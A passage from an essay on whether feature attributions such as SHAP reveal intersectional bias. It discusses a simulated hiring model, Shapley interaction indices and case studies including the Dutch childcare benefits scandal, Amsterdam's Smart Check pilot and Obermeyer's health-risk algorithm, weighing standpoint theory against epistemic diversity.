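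This gets worse as the group gets smaller. If only a tenth of applicants were Black and a tenth were women, a Black woman's attributions for race and gender would each grow to about −0.50, while their average size across all applicants would shrink to 0.018. An employer could reject every Black woman who applied, and the bars for race and gender would be barely visible on the chart.

Huang and colleagues are therefore right about averaging, but their case against SHAP itself is weaker. They say that SHAP systematically underestimates intersectional bias because it evaluates many changes that make no difference, such as turning a white man into a white woman. They suggest adding up the attributions for race and gender as a rough measure of the bias. For a Black woman in the small model, that sum is −0.92, which is the whole gap between the average recommendation and hers, as completeness requires.

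They would prefer a method that treats "being a Black woman" as a single feature. That feature would also get −0.92 for her, but its average over all applicants would be 0.15, less than the combined 0.24 for race and gender. So the change they ask for would make the bias look smaller in the summary.

Their other complaint is that SHAP can't show that a bias is intersectional, because it relies on a linear regression. Kernel SHAP uses the regression only to calculate Shapley values, and the model it explains need not be linear. But the output is a list of separate numbers, so, as in the loan example, a Black woman who sees −0.46 twice can't tell whether the employer penalises each trait or only the combination. A score that started at 1.29 and lost 0.645 for being Black and another 0.645 for being a woman would give her the same report.

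She could find out by comparing her report with a Black man's. If the employer penalised each trait separately, his race would also count −0.46. In the biased system it counts −0.10. Applicants who pool their attributions can detect a pattern that none of them could see alone, as the tenants did with their refusal letters.

In one respect, the small model is an easier test for SHAP than the simulation was, because bias produces smaller attributions when a system rejects most applicants. The simulated system rejected 72% of applicants, so its average score was about 0.28, and a rejected woman's five attributions had to add up to about −0.28. If she also lacked experience, race and gender would share that small total with a legitimate reason for rejection.

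### Why experts might not look

Huang and colleagues argue against what they call technical XAI (explainable AI), the view that specialists in explanation methods can detect and interpret bias more or less by themselves. On this view, other people come in later, to judge whether the bias is wrong and what to do about it.

The argument's first premise is that we can detect a highly context-dependent property only if we know a lot about its context. For example, nobody can identify a king by examining his body, because he could lose the throne without changing physically. The second premise is that being a particular kind of bias is also highly context-dependent. A penalty for certain American zip codes is probably a racial bias, but someone who has never heard of housing segregation could easily overlook the bias.

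Huang and colleagues then claim that, in practice, technical experts will not always have the knowledge they need, because experts tend to share assumptions and methods, and hermeneutical injustice keeps the concepts of marginalised groups from becoming widely known. They conclude that technical XAI is not a reliable way to find bias.

"Not always" is weak support for "not reliable", since a team that occasionally lacks the relevant knowledge could still find most biases. The zip code example supports the argument better than the simulation does. The simulated data had columns for race and gender, so the imaginary team knew what those features meant but hadn't thought to look at them together.

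Huang and colleagues propose replacing technical XAI with integrated XAI, in which a diverse group of people, especially members of marginalised groups, help design and use explanation methods. Experts would learn to be more modest about their viewpoint. Firms would run several methods side by side, each built on different assumptions, so that one could reveal what another missed.

Oddly, no Black woman takes part in Huang and colleagues' example of how this would work. A human resources officer tells the technical team about the history of intersectionality, and the team then calculates averages for each subgroup. This fits Toole's view that outsiders can learn what people know from a standpoint they don't share. Crenshaw developed a theory from the experience of Black women who went to court, and an engineer can now learn that theory quickly. The case for including affected people in an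 audit therefore has to rest on patterns that nobody has documented yet.

Huang and colleagues consider the objection that they rigged their example. They answer that real biases often depend on combinations of features and often affect minorities. Recent work on real data partly supports them. *Failing on Bias Mitigation* (2026), a case study of government data, describes a neural network that was fair to people in the category "Africa" in general but significantly unfair to African Muslims.

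*Beyond Demographic Balance* (2026) examines a model that predicts which intensive care patients will die. The model identified 33 of the 41 Black patients who died (80%). It identified 17 of 18 among Black women insured through Medicare, the American public programme mainly for older people, but two of five among Black women whose insurance fell under "Other". One more correct prediction would have raised that last figure from 40% to 60%, so it is only a reason to look further. Both studies measured errors, so they show that the problem exists but not that an attribution report would have hidden it.

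### Measuring the combination

Software can also measure a joint effect directly. The Shapley interaction index, which Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens introduced in 1999, compares what two features do together with what each does alone. In the form that *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) gives, with $d$ for the number of features, it is

$$\phi_{ij} = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-2)!}{(d-1)!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i,j\}) - v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S\cup\{j\}) + v(S)\bigr]$$

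With only two features, the sum has a single term:

$$0 - 0.71 - 0.71 + 0.916 \approx -0.50$$

A Black woman's −0.92 then splits into −0.21 for being Black, −0.21 for being a woman and −0.50 for the combination. The employer isn't biased against Black men or white women, but each trait still gets −0.21 because learning that an applicant is Black, or a woman, makes it more likely that the applicant is a Black woman. An ordinary attribution divides the −0.50 equally between the two traits, so each ends up at −0.46.

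The two penalties compound, but a reader might take the index of −0.50 to mean that they overlap, because *TN-SHAP-G* describes a positive index as synergy and a negative one as redundancy. If the model predicted rejection instead of acceptance, the same bias would have an index of +0.50.

Huang and colleagues say in a footnote that confirming the bias conclusively would require a new method that treats two features as a unit. Most of what they wanted already existed. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) had defined SHAP interaction values for pairs of features. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) presents these values as a matrix that separates each feature's own effect from the effects it shares with others. *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values* (2020) explains how to calculate the importance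 of several features as one block, or of one feature within a chosen part of the population.

These methods need much more computation as the number of features grows. Huang and colleagues say that a real hiring system may use about a hundred features, which makes 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. The software package in *shapiq* (2024) can calculate 18 indices exactly, but only for small problems. For larger problems, *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) describes the existing estimators as either slow or inaccurate.

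Nobody can read thousands of interaction values either. *Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations* (Xu, Cüppers and Vreeken, 2024) sorts the features into blocks whose members interact and reports one number for each block. In the small model, race and gender would form a block with a value of −0.92. This format seems best for an applicant, because she can see that the two traits counted together without learning what an interaction index is.

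Interaction values still need a sensible summary, because a chart of averages would dilute the −0.50 as well. In the small model, the average size of the interaction over all applicants is 0.17. Averages of ordinary attributions have a further defect. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) points out that a feature's own effect and its share of an interaction can cancel before averaging. For example, a Black man's −0.10 for race is the sum of −0.21 and +0.10 (the figures are rounded). Adding the sizes of the two pieces instead would raise the averages for race and gender from 0.12 to 0.20.

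Another remedy is to divide the population wherever a feature's effect changes. *REPID* (2022) and *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) propose regional explanations, which cover part of the population rather than one person or everyone. The 2023 paper gives an example from COMPAS, a data set about criminal defendants, where individual explanations could reveal a bias that the global one hides. If we divided the small model's applicants by gender, we would see that race doesn't affect the outcome for men but decides it for women.

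### Comparing outcomes, and choosing whom to compare

Anyone who counted the rejections in the simulation could have found the bias without an attribution. The system rejected all ten Black women and about 76 (69%) of the other 110 applicants, although the groups were equally qualified.

An auditor with access to the model can run an even simpler test by changing each applicant's recorded race, leaving everything else alone and counting the decisions that change. In the small model, 29% of decisions change, all of them about women. The auditor doesn't need to suspect a bias against Black women beforehand, because the test reveals who is affected. But it requires race to be one of the model's inputs, and lenders usually leave it out, so a model that discriminates through proxies would pass.

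Comparing rejection rates one trait at a time can also miss bias. *Fairness seen as Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) mentions a toy case in which gender alone and ethnicity alone explain none of the variation in outcomes, but together they explain as much as possible. This would happen if a firm had equal numbers of applicants in all four groups and accepted only Black women and white men. Women, men, Black applicants and white applicants would each have a 50% acceptance rate. SHAP would do better here because it would give each trait an attribution of +0.25 or −0.25 for every applicant.

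Small numbers are a bigger problem. If the simulated system had picked its 86 rejections at random, all ten Black women would have been among them about 3% of the time. Rejecting all ten is suspicious if somebody had a reason to check Black women in particular. But an auditor who checks thirty groups of that size should expect about one such result by luck, and *Beyond Demographic Balance* has thirty combinations of ethnicity, gender and insurance.

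The number of possible groups grows quickly with the number of traits. Ten yes-or-no traits define 59,048 overlapping groups, if we count every combination of answers to one or more of them, and in a pool of 120 applicants most of these groups would have few members or none. Methods such as *Fairpriori* (2024) search for biased subgroups automatically, which helps when the data set is large. In a small data set, the search will turn up many groups against which the model looks biased only by chance. Knowing beforehand which groups are worth checking helps by reducing the number of tests.

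Some methods explicitly require this knowledge. Ruess (2024), in *Fairness Analysis with Shapley-Owen Effects*, measures how much a set of features, such as gender and ethnicity, contributes to the variation in a model's decisions. Someone must first specify which sets are sensitive and how much influence is acceptable, and Ruess notes that this depends on the social context. The measure also takes a lot of computation, and the paper opens with a remark by two computer scientists: "There is something unfair about a concept of 'fairness' that requires a supercomputer".

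Huang and colleagues also discuss the objection that experts who know about a bias can search for it exhaustively. They reply that people outside a group often don't know which biases it faces. This reply is now much weaker for race and gender, since any competent auditor knows to check results for Black women. It is much stronger for groups that the data doesn't identify. No search will find "tenants whose landlords offer only six-month leases" or "claimants whose benefits arrived late" unless somebody has recorded those facts, and the people in these groups are the most likely to suggest recording them.

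### Explanations that fit some groups better than others

In the simulation, the bias was no longer visible once the team averaged the attributions. Even before averaging, explanations can describe the model less accurately for one group than for others.

In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested explanation methods that imitate a complicated model with a simple one. They measured how often the imitation agreed with the original for different groups, using data on incomes, law students, intensive care patients and criminal defendants. The largest gap was in the law school data, where LIME's imitation of a neural network agreed with it 21 percentage points less often for the worst-served racial group than on average.

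Uneven errors like these can make a biased model look fair. Suppose a model approves 80% of men and 60% of women, while its simple imitation approves 75% of men and 70% of women. Someone who studied only the imitation would see a gap of 5 points instead of 20. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that the missing part always equals the difference between the groups' average errors, which is 15 points here because the imitation's rate is 5 points too low for men and 10 points too high for women.

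SHAP showed no fidelity gap between groups when it used every feature, because completeness guarantees that result. When Balagopalan and colleagues kept only some of the features, gaps appeared and grew as the list got shorter. Lenders shorten the list whenever they send an applicant her top four reasons.

Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, used a stricter test. They added random noise to every feature except the five that an explanation ranked highest, then checked how much the prediction changed. A large change means the explanation missed something important. They also measured how much explanations changed after small changes to the input, how much they varied between two runs of the software, and how many features they included.

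Dai and colleagues compared groups by sex or race on 162 combinations of data set, model, explanation method and measure, and found a statistically significant difference in 18.5% of them. Chance would produce about 5%. Of the 36 combinations of data set, model and method, 56% had a significant difference on at least one measure. SHAP explanations differed significantly between groups in 29.6% of tests, and significant gaps in faithfulness were more common with neural networks than with simple models. But 11 of the 30 significant differences were in the number of features in the explanation, which they don't regard as a fault in itself. A model may really use more information about one group than another.

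Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025) later extended these tests from tables to language models in *Gender Bias in Explainability*. They gave five models pairs of sentences that differed only in words such as "she" and "he", along with records of criminal defendants written out as text, and tested six attribution methods on seven measures of quality. Of 5,040 combinations, 72.4% showed a statistically significant difference between the genders, and in 54.8% the difference was also considerable. For SHAP, 59% showed a difference that was both significant and considerable.

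Dhaini and colleagues conclude that the attribution methods themselves contribute to the differences, not only biased training data. They also trained two models from scratch on sentences in which the genders were perfectly balanced, and more than 80% of those runs still showed significant differences.

The differences are less serious than these percentages suggest. A difference counts as "considerable" here if it is at least a fifth of a standard deviation, which statisticians usually call a small effect. In two of the four data sets, the model's task was to identify the gender in the sentence, so gender mattered as much as it could. The differences were generally less frequent in the other two. The largest model had 355 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

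The marginalised group does not always get the worse explanations, so someone has to measure the gap in each case. In the 2025 study, which gender got better explanations depended on the model and the measure. Balagopalan and colleagues also found that the worst-served group was not always the minority.

For the smallest groups this is very hard to do. Balagopalan and colleagues left out intersectional groups because they had too few people in them. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *MESD*, propose a measure for such groups, which compares how stable their explanations are when the inputs change slightly. To avoid being misled by noise, they pull each small group's score towards the average for everyone:

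$$\tilde S = \alpha S + (1-\alpha)\bar S, \qquad \alpha = \frac{n}{n+\lambda}$$

Here $S$ is the group's own score, $\bar S$ is the average, $n$ is the number of people in the group, and the analyst chooses $\lambda$. Popoola and Sheppard make this adjustment separately for people with each true outcome. Suppose a group of ten scores 0.5, the average is 0.9 and the analyst sets $\lambda$ to 40. The adjusted score is 0.82, which removes four-fifths of the gap. Popoola and Sheppard partly make up for this by giving extra weight to the worst-off groups when they combine the scores. The adjustment is sensible because ten people's scores could easily be low by chance, but if the problem is real, the report will still understate it.

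## Have affected people found faults that developers missed?

If a report understates a real problem in a group of ten, those ten people may still know about it. So far, the evidence for this comes from philosophers' examples and a simulated hiring study in which no affected person took part. Real cases are messier, but for each one we can ask who noticed the fault first, what they knew that the developers didn't, and whether a feature attribution would have shown it. Standpoint theorists would also ask whether the insight came from one person's experience or from people working it out together.

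### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office pays parents part of the cost of childcare. During the 2010s it wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, often over a missing signature or a late payment, and made them repay large sums at once. Some families lost their homes, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the tax office consistently refused to tell parents what they had done wrong.

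People connected with a childminding agency called Dadim were among the first to suspect a pattern. The tax office stopped the benefits of more than 300 families who used the agency, according to Advocatie, a Dutch legal news site. Its owner showed his wife, the lawyer Eva González Pérez, a handful of the families' letters, none of which gave a reason. She has represented more than forty affected parents since late 2014. Each parent had only one letter, but González Pérez could compare many of them, like the tenants who compare their refusals.

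The suspicion about nationality reached the authorities separately. *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), starts with a tip from April 2017. An unnamed person told the authority that the tax office kept spreadsheets of parents' dual nationalities and probably checked non-Dutch parents more often. The tax office replied that it had no data on the dual nationality of Dutch parents and didn't use nationality to select anyone for extra checks. Two years later, the director of the benefits department conceded that the first statement was incorrect and the second incomplete.

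The office had used a risk model since 2013. The model learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications and scored new ones on several dozen indicators, including whether the parent was Dutch and how far the family lived from its childcare. Every month, staff checked the hundred applications with the highest scores, but they could not see why these had scored so high.

The parents knew nothing about the nationality indicator that the developers didn't. The tax office could see it on its own scorecards but didn't regard it as a fault. The office dropped the indicator in October 2018 because nationality had stopped predicting errors. The parents did know that a late payment isn't fraud, but nobody in the office with the power to act seems to have believed them.

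An attribution would have exposed the indicator easily. The model's scorecard added up points, and in May 2018 the points for Dutch and non-Dutch parents differed by nine. Suppose one applicant in ten wasn't Dutch. Compared with the average applicant, nationality would then add 8.1 points of risk to a non-Dutch parent's score and take 0.9 off a Dutch parent's. A single non-Dutch parent with this list could have shown in an afternoon what the authority took more than three years to establish. (In a summary averaged over all applicants, the 8.1 would shrink to 1.6.)

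But the same list would have misled a parent with both a Dutch and a Moroccan passport. The model treated her as Dutch, so her attribution would have shown nationality counting slightly in her favour. The office's fraud investigators also used nationality outside the model. They searched for unusual numbers of applications from particular nationalities, and in two investigations they requested data on every applicant of a certain nationality. If she suspected that the office had held her Moroccan nationality against her, she could have been right even though the model had not counted it. The Dadim case seems to have begun with an inspection of the agency's books, and if so, no attribution of the risk model would have explained those letters.

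The parents also could not have measured the scale of the problem, because that required the whole data set. NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (2022) reports that the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights analysed all the applications from 2014 and 2018 and found that parents of foreign descent were up to twice as likely to face checks.

### Amsterdam consults its benefit recipients

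In 2019, Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model that would choose which welfare applications to investigate. The city wanted to avoid another scandal and did nearly everything that guides to ethical AI recommend. It also gave journalists several versions of the model and ran the journalists' tests on the city's data. The result was Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw.

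In late 2021 the developers presented their plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates. One member, Anke van der Vliet, had helped found the group Women on Welfare in the late 1970s. Of the groups in these cases, the council was probably the most likely to have achieved a standpoint in Toole's sense.

The council asked the city to stop. According to the city's own account on openresearch.amsterdam, the council said in March 2022 that treating a person's year of birth as a sign of fraud was discriminatory. It also objected to the use of algorithms on citizens' data without democratic control, and called the scheme disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

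That last objection rests partly on arithmetic. Of 1,000 applications, about 30 would be fraudulent. A screen that caught all 30 and wrongly flagged a tenth of the rest would also flag 97 honest people, more than three for every fraudster. The city could reply that it was also looking for honest mistakes, which are more common. But whether to search everyone's data for so few cases is a question about the model's purpose, which feature attribution does not address.

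The city removed age and some other variables and carried on. In May 2022 it tested the first model, which wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch people. How much more often depends on what we count. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the figures:

| | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 53.0% | 34.6% |
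| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of applicants with nothing to investigate | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 33.3% | 39.6% |

The city chose the second row as its measure of fairness because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to face one. An honest applicant would presumably care more about the third row, where the difference is 70%. In the last row, the model looks biased against the Dutch. The council members' knowledge of what an investigation does to a household could have been useful here, but they had stopped working with the city by then.

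To correct the bias, the developers changed how much weight each past case had in the training data, and the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants almost disappeared. In its Algorithm Register entry for the model, *Researchworthiness*, the city promised more equal treatment than staff provided on almost all sensitive characteristics. In the summer of 2023, the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 new applications. This time it wrongly flagged Dutch people more often than others, and women 22% more often than men. According to the journalists, it also flagged more people than intended and was no better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate. The city described the model's accuracy more favorably but agreed that nobody could rule out discrimination.

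The alderman in charge ended the pilot that November. In 2024 the city also abolished the Participation Council (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024).

The bias found in the first test and the pilot is weak evidence that the council had been right all along. The council had predicted discrimination in general, shortly after a national scandal about discrimination, and the only variable mentioned in the city's account is age. The account doesn't mention a warning about men, who did worse in the first test, or about women and Dutch people, who did worse in the pilot. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, believed the council would never have approved any version. If he was right, its rejection of this one is little evidence of its ability to spot faults.

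The council's members were better at identifying bias in the caseworkers' decisions. When the city measured its existing process for comparison, it found that staff wrongly flagged women and Dutch people more often. Van der Vliet was unimpressed, because the council had always said the process was discriminatory. After the pilot, the city went back to that process.

Neither the council nor the city seems to have found the bias against parents. Lighthouse found it by asking the city to compare results for applicants with and without children, which the city confirmed it had never done. The first model was already more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents, and the correction for nationality made this worse. The journalists had reason to look because they had already found a bias against parents in a similar model in Rotterdam. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes argue in *Motherhood in the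 Datafied Welfare State* that anyone who had studied the Rotterdam model's categories against the history of Dutch welfare could have seen its biases before the city used it. This supports Dror, who expects historians and social scientists to be best placed to know.

Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that adds up a readable contribution from each feature, so its attributions could be read without SHAP. But they couldn't show the effect of gender, nationality or parenthood, because none of these was among the model's 15 features. The bias became visible only when someone compared the flags with what investigators later found, group by group. The reweighted model looked fair on one set of applicants and unfair on the next, and reading its feature contributions wouldn't have revealed the change.

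### What patients knew about their knees

In the next case, patients didn't have to persuade anyone, because researchers used their answers to a questionnaire. Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than other patients whose X-rays look equally bad to a radiologist. One possible explanation was that something outside the knee, such as stress, caused the extra pain.

Pierson, Cutler and colleagues (2021), in *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations*, trained a neural network to predict from knee X-rays how much pain patients reported. Developers would normally train such a network to reproduce radiologists' grades. They tested the network on 1,295 other people.

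The radiologists' grades accounted for 9% of the racial gap in pain, and the network's predictions accounted for 43%. If Black patients reported 10 points more pain on average, the gap would be 9.1 points among patients with the same grade and 5.7 points among patients to whom the network gave the same severity. Much of the extra pain therefore came from something visible in the X-rays that the standard grades missed. Doctors had developed those grades decades earlier, in white British populations.

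No attribution would have revealed this fault in a model trained on the grades, because the mistake was in what the model had learned to predict. Even a perfectly faithful heat map would have highlighted the features that radiologists look for, and a radiologist would have approved of it.

The patients supplied the crucial evidence, since nobody else could know how much their knees hurt. They did this by filling in a form, which took no collective reflection. In Toole's terms, this is an epistemic advantage without a standpoint, and every patient has it about her own pain, including rich white patients. It mattered more for Black patients because the official measure served them worse. The patients couldn't have known that the cause was in the knee. Pierson and colleagues needed thousands of X-rays to find that out, and their network reduced the unexplained gap partly because it was trained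 on data from patients of different races and incomes.

### Users as auditors

People also find faults simply by using a product. Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) collect cases of this in *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* and argue that users can find problems that formal audits miss, even if they know nothing about how the algorithm works.

One of their cases is Twitter's photo-cropping tool. In September 2020 Colin Madland, a white man who worked at a Canadian university, posted a screenshot to show that video-call software kept erasing his Black colleague's head. He then noticed that Twitter's preview of the screenshot showed only him. Other users began testing pairs of faces and posting the results. Twitter had tested the tool for bias before releasing it and found none.

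The company's researchers Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra later measured the effect. *Image Cropping on Twitter* (2021) reports that the tool departed from equal treatment by 4 percentage points in favour of white people over Black people, and by 8 points in favour of women over men. Users were right that the tool favoured white people, although their most popular examples made the bias look much bigger than it was. Some had also complained that the tool cropped photos of women to show their bodies. The researchers found that only about three crops in a hundred missed the head, for both men and women, often because the tool had picked out something like the number on a sports shirt.

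In another well-known case, the suspicion of discrimination seems to have been wrong. In 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained that Apple's new credit card had given him twenty times his wife's credit limit, although they shared their finances. Other couples reported similar differences. The New York State Department of Financial Services examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants and found no unlawful discrimination (*Report on Apple Card Investigation*, 2021). Couples who share their money can still have very different credit histories, for example if one of them has only ever used the other's card.

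A feature attribution might have answered this complaint on the first day by showing that credit history accounted for the difference. It would not have settled whether it's fair to hold a thin credit history against a wife whose husband opened all the accounts. The other cases may be unrepresentative, because researchers tend to write about users who turned out to be right, and nobody has counted the suspicions that proved wrong.

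Controlled studies avoid some of this problem. *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing* (DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues, 2022) used interviews, diaries and group workshops to study how people look for harmful behaviour in algorithms. People's own experiences of bias strongly influenced where they looked and how they interpreted what they found. They also relied on one another to make sense of it. This is close to what standpoint theorists would expect, both in the search and in the interpretation. However, the study didn't measure how many faults people missed.

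Lam, Gordon and colleagues (2022) came closer to measuring this in *End-User Audits*. They asked 17 people without technical training to audit a popular model that detects toxic comments. Each person rated a small number of comments, and software then estimated how that person would rate the rest and showed where those ratings differed from the model's. The participants found problems that experts had already documented, but also some that experts had rarely reported, such as veiled hate speech that the model missed and slurs that it flagged even when the groups they once insulted were using them with pride. The study compared these findings with earlier expert audits, not with audits by experts using the same software, so the software may account for some of the difference.

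Neither study shows that marginalised people are better than anyone else at finding these faults. Kingsley, Zhi and colleagues (2024) looked at the question directly in *Investigating What Factors Influence Users' Rating of Harmful Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination*. They showed 2,197 people image search results, including some that earlier researchers had identified as biased. People from marginalised gender and sexual orientation groups rated the examples as more harmful than others did, but people from marginalised racial groups didn't show the same pattern. Experience of discrimination also affected the ratings, as did having friends or relatives in a marginalised group, which people in any social position can have.

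Higher harm ratings don't necessarily mean better detection, though. Someone who rates every page of search results as harmful will catch all the biased ones but also raise many false alarms. To tell sensitivity from accuracy, we would need to know how the same people rate unbiased results.

Campaigners often treat it as settled that affected people find faults developers miss. Styles, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Interrogative Reasoning and the Problem with the “Human in the Loop”*, state that people closest to a harm are often the first to recognise it and the last to be believed by institutions. Their organisation consulted roughly 409 residents of Austin, Texas, whose views informed recommendations on the city's AI policy. That shows residents can influence policy, but not that they noticed faults before anyone else did. Thirteen community organisations are now trying out the method,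 and the results are incomplete.

These audits also differ from the Dutch cases in how easily people can repeat a test. A Twitter user can try another pair of faces in seconds, but a benefit claimant gets one decision and can't reapply with Dutch nationality to see whether the answer changes. User audits work best on systems that anyone can query as often as they like, and few lenders or welfare offices allow that.

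### Harms that no single life reveals

American hospitals use software to choose patients with complicated illnesses for programmes that give them extra help. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one such model in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, using a large hospital's records on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. Patients above a certain score qualified automatically. At that score, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than white patients.

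The model, which didn't use race, predicted the cost of each patient's care about equally well for Black and white patients, but the hospital used the prediction to measure who needed help. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had less access to care, so the model scored them as healthier. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the bias would raise the share of Black patients among those who automatically qualified for help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

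As far as the published record shows, no patient noticed this, and it's hard to see how one could have. A woman the hospital didn't invite into the programme might never learn it existed. If she did, she still couldn't know that a white man with fewer illnesses had got a place. Even if every Black patient at the hospital had compared experiences, they would also have needed the white patients' records.

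An attribution wouldn't have helped her either. It would have correctly divided her predicted cost among inputs such as past bills and diagnoses, and shown her that her low bills had lowered her score. As in the knee study, the fault was in the choice of target. Feature attributions explain the prediction that developers chose to make, but can't show that the developers should have predicted something else.

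Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault because they had the model's scores, its inputs and data on the patients' later health. Outsiders rarely get all three. But affected people might well have objected if asked beforehand whether spending on a person's care is a good measure of how ill she is. Many Black patients know what it's like to go without care they need. To connect that experience to the model, they would only have needed someone to tell them in plain words what it predicted.

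### A special advantage, or the value of a mixed group?

These cases give developers reasons to involve affected people, but the reasons could be of two kinds. Jeong (2024), in *Epistemic Diversity and Epistemic Advantage*, distinguishes two causal theories that feminist philosophers tend to conflate.

The epistemic diversity thesis is about groups. People from different backgrounds have different biases, so they are less likely to agree on a mistake. They also have more information between them and can notice assumptions that a uniform group would not question. The thesis doesn't rank any background above another, so a white accountant would improve a team of benefit claimants for the same reasons that a claimant would improve a team of accountants.

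The other theory, the thesis of epistemic advantage, is about the members. It holds that oppression, combined with the critical awareness that standpoint theorists describe, makes a person a better inquirer. The most influential explanation, "double vision," is that such a person has had to learn how the powerful think, so she can compare their view with her own and notice what power relations obscure.

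Jeong distinguishes a strong version of this thesis from a weak one. According to the strong version, marginalised people are better inquirers across a whole field, such as the study of poverty, once we hold money and education equal. The weak version is only that they can see some useful things others can't. Jeong argues that the weak version isn't a rival to the diversity thesis, because it just describes what marginalised people bring to a mixed group. Knowing statistics also lets a researcher do things others can't, but we wouldn't call statisticians better at studying poverty in general.

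If a claimant replaces one of five engineers auditing a benefits model, both the diversity thesis and the strong advantage thesis predict that the team will improve. Their predictions differ when claimants replace a second engineer and then a third. The diversity thesis predicts that each new claimant will add less than the one before, and that a team without any engineers will have its own blind spots. The strong advantage thesis predicts that the team will keep improving, at least if the claimants have had the same training.

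None of these studies made that comparison, but the cases fit the diversity thesis better. In the childcare scandal, the parents had the letters, a lawyer put them together, and investigators obtained the scorecards. In Amsterdam, the council objected to the use of age, the city's analysts found bias against migrants, and journalists found bias against parents. Each missed something that another found. The person who started the Twitter audit was white and was paying attention because of a Black colleague.

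A standpoint theorist could reply that Jeong sets the bar for the strong version too high. Toole, for example, claims an advantage only in knowing how marginalisation works. How a benefits office treats its claimants is a narrower subject than poverty, but it's a real one, and nobody would define it as whatever claimants know best. On that subject the Dutch parents knew better than the officials, who denied using nationality to select people for checks. This is probably the best evidence for double vision in any of these cases. But the parents had no such advantage in knowing how the office's model worked, and an honest official with the scorecard could have corrected both the parents and the other officials.

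The diversity thesis doesn't specify which differences matter, so a team could call itself diverse after adding a left-handed engineer. The weak advantage thesis suggests adding people who know things that the institution has reasons not to hear. Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, distinguish belonging to a marginalised group from holding a standpoint, so a developer who recruits by demographic category alone may not get the knowledge she wants.

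A project that recruits the right people can still easily lose what they know. When people label comments as toxic or harmless to train a model, developers often settle disagreements by majority vote. If two of three labellers don't recognise a phrase from African American English as friendly, the vote removes the third labeller's knowledge from the data, and researchers have found models that wrongly flag such posts as toxic. Mixed groups have an advantage only if their members listen to each other. Amsterdam acted on its Participation Council's objection to using age, but continued the experiment when the council called for all of it to end.

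## Do attributions help people detect unfair treatment?

If the Dutch tax office had sent parents an attribution, a non-Dutch parent could have seen that her nationality counted against her. Researchers have run several experiments on whether attributions help people detect unfair treatment in general, but most measured whether readers felt that a model was unfair, not whether they could find out if it was.

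### Suspicion and detection

Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s for tasks such as spotting aircraft on a radar screen, separates the two. Suppose a reader looks at a hundred unfair decisions and a hundred fair ones, and has to say which are unfair. If she objects to an unfair decision, she scores a hit. If she objects to a fair one, she raises a false alarm. A measure called d′ ("d-prime") combines the two rates to show how well she can tell the decisions apart:

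$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false alarm rate})$$

Here $z$ converts a rate into standard deviations on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Someone who guesses scores 0.

Now suppose that the reader gets attributions, with these results:

| | Without attributions | With attributions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair decisions she objects to | 60% | 80% |
| Fair decisions she objects to | 50% | 70% |
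| d′ | 0.25 | 0.32 |

She caught 20 more unfair decisions, which would look like a success if we counted only hits, but she also objected to 20 more fair ones. The share of her objections that were right fell from 55% (60 of 110) to 53% (80 of 150). She has become more suspicious, but d′ barely changed, so she is not much better at telling unfair decisions from fair ones.

More suspicion can still be useful. A regulator who can check each complaint quickly, for example by changing one input and running the model again, might accept many false alarms to catch more unfair decisions. That trade isn't worthwhile if each complaint takes a lawyer six months, or if officials stop listening after a run of mistaken ones. To decide whether it is worthwhile, we need both the hit rate and the false alarm rate, and an experiment in which every decision is unfair can only measure the hit rate.

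### What data scientists overlook

Professionals are the obvious group to compare decision subjects with, and they don't set a very high standard. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues asked six data scientists at a large technology company which problems they ran into at work. The researchers then planted those problems in American census data from 1994, trained models to predict who earned more than $50,000, and watched eleven data scientists examine the results. All eleven got a printed tutorial. Five used SHAP, and six used a readable additive model of the kind Amsterdam later chose for Smart Check.

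| Planted fault | Found by |
|---|---|
| For one in ten high earners, the average age (38) replaced the real one | 4 of 11 |
| The same type of employer appeared under three names | 1 of 11 |
| Education appeared in two columns | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours were sorted into arbitrary ranges | 3 of 11 |

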